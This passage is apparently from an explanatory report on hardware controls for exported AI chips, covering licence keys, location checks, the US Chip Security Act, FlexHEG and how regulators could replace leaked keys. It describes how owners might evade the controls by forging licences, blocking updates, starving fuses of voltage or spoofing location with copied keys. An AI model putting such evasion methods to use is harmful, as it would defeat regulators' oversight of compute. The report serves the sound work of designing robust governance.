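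He also borrows the RAND researchers' idea that a chip should measure its own use in several ways, so that tampering with one meter would produce a mismatch. The chip would then discard what remained of its licence. Like the rest of the first version, this makes cheating harder but not impossible.

The dilution figures support starting early. If computing power kept growing 2.5 times a year, the first-version chips would make up 16% of it after two years and 2.6% after four, the range of dates when the sturdier hardware might arrive. The four cases also suggest that the first version could discourage theft and smuggling by ordinary companies, but that regulators should not rely on it to restrain a rival state, which could defeat it with one stolen key.

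NVIDIA opposes built-in controls and has argued that they would give hackers and hostile states a ready-made target. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes the company's 2025 slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, makes a related argument about an early version of the US bill.

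The objection is partly right. Under a licensing scheme, a thief who destroyed every copy of the regulator's key could stop the whole fleet without installing anything on it, which isn't possible with unlicensed chips. But NVIDIA's firmware signing key is already a target. Someone who stole it could write firmware that stopped the chips from working, though they would have to install it on each machine. Licensing would add a second key to protect and make the firmware key more valuable to steal, because chip owners would have a reason to want it.

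### The Chip Security Act

The main US bill on this subject, the Chip Security Act, is meant to detect smuggling and would not create a licence key. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In June he proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill.

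In that version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Commerce Department would have one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips designed for data centres. The mechanism could be a regular on-site audit, a statement from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, or an electronic location check. The amendment specifies that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or a location check that needs new hardware. It also doesn't apply to chips inside the United States. The early version that the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law criticised would have had officials study mechanisms that slow a chip down or switch it off.

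A leaked device identity key could still undermine the location check, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds for the round trip can't have come from more than 1,000 kilometres away. The server must also verify which chip replied, usually by checking a signature made with the chip's device identity key. Someone who had copied that key could answer from an approved data centre while the chip was in another country.

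The harm from such a leak would differ from the harm under licensing, because a thief could hide smuggled chips but couldn't use the location check to stop anyone's chips from working. The amendment would let Commerce require companies to report a failed check, with reasonable time to repair the mechanism. It has no rules on how chip makers should store, revoke or replace the mechanism's keys.

Within two years of enactment, Commerce would also have to study stronger protections, including whether they would create new vulnerabilities and how much it would cost to defeat them at scale. That estimate could replace the invented prices above. Commerce could then take up to two more years to require the stronger mechanisms, so they might not arrive until about four years after enactment.

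In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a critic who claims no legal expertise, notes that the 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days, not a year, for the basic requirement. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them. This would matter most after a leak that made attestations unreliable, when inspections might be the best remaining evidence.

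The feasibility of the location checks is also disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). NVIDIA had not confirmed this.

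Congress had not passed the bill by 3 December 2026. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues wrote that lawmakers were circulating revised wording for the final defence bill, so the text may differ from Huizenga's June version. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65%.

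Pressure had grown after Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, admitted under oath on 1 December that some of the company's chips had reached China, as The Business Times reported in *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

Some controls are moving ahead without the bill. On 16 November Commerce issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to Lau and colleagues. Two weeks later NVIDIA said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location and identity of their chips with Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. If the tool identifies chips by the keys burned into their fuses, a leak of those keys would weaken it just as it would weaken the location check.

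## How could a new key reach chips whose owners do not want it?

Phone and browser makers can send out a replacement key and wait for users to install it, because the update protects users from attackers and rarely takes anything away from them. The owner of a governed AI chip may have a reason to refuse the update. If the regulator's licence key has leaked, the owner can use it to run the chip without permission until the update replaces it.

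The owner also controls every step of the update. The chip has to receive signed firmware with the new key, restart into it, and burn the fuses that rule out the old version. The owner can keep the firmware off the machine or refuse to restart it. Burning the fuses also takes electricity, which the owner supplies. Petrie notes, in the 2025 paper on embedded off-switches, that writing to fuses needs a high-voltage source that an attacker might be able to disable.

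A regulator can't force a new key onto a chip with a remote command, because the owner could block the command as easily as the key. Withholding licences puts pressure on the owner only if the owner can't sign a licence without the regulator.

### Making the update a condition of the next licence

Before issuing a chip's next licence, the regulator in Petrie's 2024 design could ask for an attestation that the chip has raised its minimum firmware version. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) puts the condition in the licence itself. Each licence names the lowest firmware version allowed, and a security processor blocks the chip if its version is lower or its last licence has expired. This suits isolated sites because the regulator doesn't need a report back from the chip.

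Suppose the manufacturer finds a flaw in version 4 and releases version 5. Licences last a week, and a reluctant owner has three unused ones that still allow version 4. The regulator now signs only licences that require version 5. The owner's current licence and the three stored ones will run out within four weeks, and the chip will then stop unless it has the update.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that shorter licences force updates sooner but make more work for operators. It suggests delivering licences to isolated sites through data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction, so nothing can leak out.

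AMD made proof of updating harder to fake on its Milan generation of server processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a flaw in these processors that AMD can't remove, because the boot ROM is fixed and the chip can't block an old bootloader. AMD raised the version number from which each processor derives its attestation key. According to the study, an attacker who goes back to the old bootloader can't compute the key for the new version, so the processor can't pass as updated. A regulator could use the same method and grant licences only for requests signed with the new version's key.

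The order in which states update their chips also matters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a state that delays its own updates until its rivals have installed theirs, and is then the only one able to break the new rules. A state might also claim that some chips were lost in transit and run them in a secret data centre. Refusing licences to the missing chips stops them from working, wherever they are.

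### When the owner can forge licences

All of this fails if the owner has the regulator's private key. A chip still on version 4 accepts licences signed with that key, so the owner can forge one with the right chip identity, a high enough number and a minimum version of 4. The owner then no longer needs genuine licences, which are the only ones that contain the regulator's new condition.

Shorter licences don't help either, just as short-lived website certificates don't stop someone who has stolen a certificate authority's key.

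A regulator can press owners to update their chips by withholding licences until they do, but this works reliably only if the licences depend on a key that hasn't leaked. It can get flawed firmware replaced, or retire a licence key on schedule before anyone steals it. After a leak, it works only on owners who don't have the stolen key. That might be most of them at first, so the update needs to go out quickly. Once a chip has installed the update and raised its minimum version, the old licence key no longer works on it.

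A leak of the manufacturer's firmware signing key would start the same race. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting AI systems against highly capable attackers, warns that an attacker who can modify an accelerator's firmware can disable its other protections, including attestation. Owners who don't yet have forged firmware would still need licences, so the regulator could push them to install the revocation.

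### Reserve keys that nobody has used

The firmware could list a second licence key whose private half is kept offline. After a leak, the regulator could start signing with the second key without waiting for the manufacturer. But the chip would keep accepting the first key until it received an instruction to stop, and the owner could block that instruction.

Designers could have the chip change keys after a fixed amount of use, so that it needs no instruction to do so. Suppose the firmware lists five licence keys and the chip burns a fuse to move to the next key after every 52 of Petrie's sample licences, which is just under a year of continuous running. Someone who stole the second key could license a chip only until it moved to the third. If the key were stolen at a random time, a chip in constant use would have about six months left on it on average.

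This uses only four fuses, but it has other costs:

- The regulator has to guard five private keys, and separately, or one break-in could take them all.

- If the regulator lost the third key, every chip would stop on reaching it unless an update had supplied a replacement.

- A chip straight from a warehouse would still accept the first key, though only for a year's use.

- The chip would have to confirm that the fuse had burned before continuing, because an owner might deliberately starve it of voltage.

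The root key in this arrangement is still the manufacturer's, in fuses. Anyone who could sign firmware could leave the timetable out.

### Several signatures on each licence

Petrie's suggestion that two thirds of an approved group of regulators sign each licence would also give owners less reason to refuse a new key. If six of nine regulators must sign and one key leaks, an owner who refuses the update gains nothing from that key alone. The regulators can then replace the stolen key through an ordinary update before owners have a reason to resist.

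Chips that never update keep accepting all nine original keys, however, so a thief could collect six over several years. A method called proactive secret sharing can prevent this. The chip stores one public key, and the matching private key exists only as nine shares, any six of which can produce a signature. From time to time the holders jointly compute new shares. Old and new shares don't work together, so a thief would need six from the same period. The public key on the chip stays the same, so the owner has no update to refuse, and the method would work even if nobody could replace that key. It relies on the holders deleting their old shares, and it can't undo a theft of six current ones.

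These signatures protect licences, but the manufacturer's key can still replace the firmware that checks them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* would require several signatures on updates as well, with a larger majority for changes to the whole system than for adjusting a number within a set range. Replacing a stolen key would probably need the larger majority, even though it is the most urgent change.

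### Firmware that expires

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes FlexHEG, a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip and a "guarantee processor". The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can block the chip's use. Its firmware contains the rules, which an agreed group can change.

In the basic version described in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must all sign every new firmware version. The manufacturer stores their public keys in the guarantee processor during assembly. An update can also change the list of approvers, so they can replace one another's keys. Each version expires after a set period, for example three months, measured by a clock inside the device. If the owner hasn't installed a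 new version by then, the device locks.

If the regulator's licence key is separate from the approvers' keys, firmware expiry limits how long forged licences work. An owner with a stolen licence key can forge licences, but the firmware that accepts them still expires, and only the approvers can sign the next version, which contains a new licence key. With three-month lifetimes, a stolen licence key would work for six or seven weeks on average after the theft, and for three months at most. The approvers can't shorten the lifetime of a version already installed, but they could start with one-month lifetimes while the firmware is new.

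A disagreement among the approvers would lock every device, so the proposal lets some of them extend the current version's lifetime. The number who must agree to an extension determines how well the scheme withstands a theft. The table assumes three approvers.

| Signatures needed for an extension | Stolen keys needed to keep old firmware running | Approvers who must refuse together to lock every device |
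|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

If one signature is enough, someone who steals any approver's key can keep extending the version that contains the leaked licence key. An approver could secretly do the same for its own data centres, which is the danger the proposal discusses. One remedy it suggests is to keep each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, but that wouldn't stop a thief who had copied the key from the device.

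Losing a key can be worse than having one stolen. A victim of theft normally still has a copy of the key, so all three approvers can sign an update that replaces it. If one approver's only copy is destroyed, nobody can approve another update, and the devices run on extensions with the same rules and keys. Requiring two signatures out of three would avoid this, but a major state might then fear that the other two approvers would impose rules on it. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues listed stolen and deleted private keys among the open research questions about the update process.

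A veto is also dangerous after a technical failure. If one state found a way round the rules on its own chips, it could refuse to sign the fix and remain the only state not bound by them. An optional fallback version, which would always let a device run at reduced performance, has a similar weakness to a last key slot that nobody can revoke, because the approvers couldn't patch a flaw in it without the owners' cooperation.

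Because the guarantee processor is separate, forged firmware or a flawed boot ROM on the AI chip shouldn't unlock the device, but the same failure in the guarantee processor would. A software update can't add the full design to existing chips, and its designers expect the strongest physical protection to take several years. O'Gara and colleagues warn that enclosures make repairs harder, and that even a low rate of false tamper alarms could interrupt work on a cluster of thousands of chips.

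### Off-switches throughout the chip

Petrie's 2025 design uses thousands of small security blocks and doesn't rely on firmware. A block might control something as simple as whether data goes left or right. Each block starts with no allowance when the chip powers on and needs a licence issued for its own fresh random number.

The blocks treat everything outside themselves as untrusted, including the chip's own firmware. Someone with the manufacturer's signing key, its last root key or a boot ROM exploit would therefore still need a licence for most of the blocks. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

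The regulator's public key is part of the circuit, so if the private key leaked, each chip would accept forged licences for the rest of its working life. The private key would also be in heavy use. In one of Petrie's calculations, each block receives two licences a day. At that rate, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would need two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second, if the regulator signed each licence separately. The regulator could therefore hardly keep the key offline.

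Petrie's idea of separate keys for separate batches would limit the damage from a leak, but it would also make the affected chips worth more to anyone trying to avoid licences. If a fleet of a million chips were split evenly among 20 keys, one leak would free 50,000 of them from licensing, and buyers could look for that batch on the used market.

Petrie also suggests building several kinds of block into each chip, so that one cryptographic weakness doesn't unlock it. Some blocks would check licences with a secret unique to the block instead of a shared public key. If a different organisation held those secrets, this could also limit the damage from a stolen signing key, because forged licences would open only some of the blocks and the chip would still compute wrongly. The secrets would need as much protection as the signing key, though, because a billion 256-bit secrets, enough for a million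 chips with 1,000 such blocks each, would fit on a 32-gigabyte memory stick.

### Warranties, sales, inspections and buy-backs

Petrie's 2024 paper lists ways to get owners to install the first licensing firmware on chips they already have, and regulators could use the same methods to replace a key. Governments could require the update by law, manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty, and the US could require it for favourable treatment of future purchases under its export rules.

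The warranty is probably the weakest of these, since a smuggler doesn't expect one. Future sales matter more to a company that is still growing. If the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold each year, a company that wants to keep its share has to add one and a half times its present capacity within a year. Losing access to new chips could easily hurt it more than keeping the old key would help. But the threat of losing that access has no effect on an owner who already can't buy chips legally, and that owner has the strongest reason to keep the old key.

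Inspectors who check for tampering can also update chips. If a chip accepts a leaked licence key, an inspector can load new firmware, restart the machine and check that the minimum version has risen. The fuses that set this minimum can't be reset, so one supervised visit ends the leaked key's use on that chip. The inspector could also revoke a leaked firmware key during the visit if a spare exists. The inspector has to find the chip first, and Petrie and colleagues suggest combining technical controls with rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

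If the last root key has leaked or the boot ROM is flawed, the only remedies are for an inspector to take the chip away or for the owner to exchange it for one with sound keys. O'Gara and colleagues assume that accelerators last about three years, or that buyers upgrade every two, so a buy-back would pay for the remaining life of a chip that its owner might soon replace anyway. For example, a hypothetical chip that cost $30,000 and lost value evenly over three years would be worth $10,000 after two, and buying back 50,000 of them would cost $500 million.

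Law-abiding owners would probably be the first to accept a buyback. A chip that runs without licences is worth more than the market price to someone who can't get a licence, so the regulator might have to pay a premium or make possession illegal. It would also have to destroy the returned chips, or some might be sold again. Making the manufacturer pay for the buyback when its key leaks would give it a reason to protect the key. Petrie similarly suggests that chip makers fund rewards for people who report flaws in the licensing system.

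The table shows whether each approach would bring a chip back under control if its owner wants to avoid the update and has access to whatever leaked.

| Approach | Where its root key is, and how to replace it | Licence key leaks | Firmware signing key leaks, spare slot left | Last root key leaks | Boot ROM is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences tied to updates (Petrie, 2024) | Manufacturer's key in fuses; a spare slot | No, the owner forges licences | No, once the chip runs forged firmware | No | No |
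| Licence keys that change after set use | The same | Yes, when the chip reaches the next key | No | No | No |
| Several signatures on each licence | The same | No, but the thief needs several keys | No | No | No |
| Expiring firmware (FlexHEG) | Approvers' keys in the guarantee processor; an update they sign | Yes, when the firmware expires, if the approvers' keys are safe | Yes, if the leaked key is the AI chip's and not the guarantee processor's | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if the flaw is in the AI chip's ROM only |
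| Embedded off-switches (Petrie, 2025) | Regulator's key in the circuit; new chips only | No | Yes, the blocks ignore firmware | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, for the same reason |
| Supervised update by an inspector | Whatever the chip already has | Yes, if the inspector finds the chip | Yes, if the inspector finds the chip | No | No |
| Buy-back or replacement | New keys in new chips | Yes, if the owner gives up the chip | Yes, if the owner gives up the chip | Yes, if the owner gives up the chip | Yes, if the new chip has a corrected ROM |
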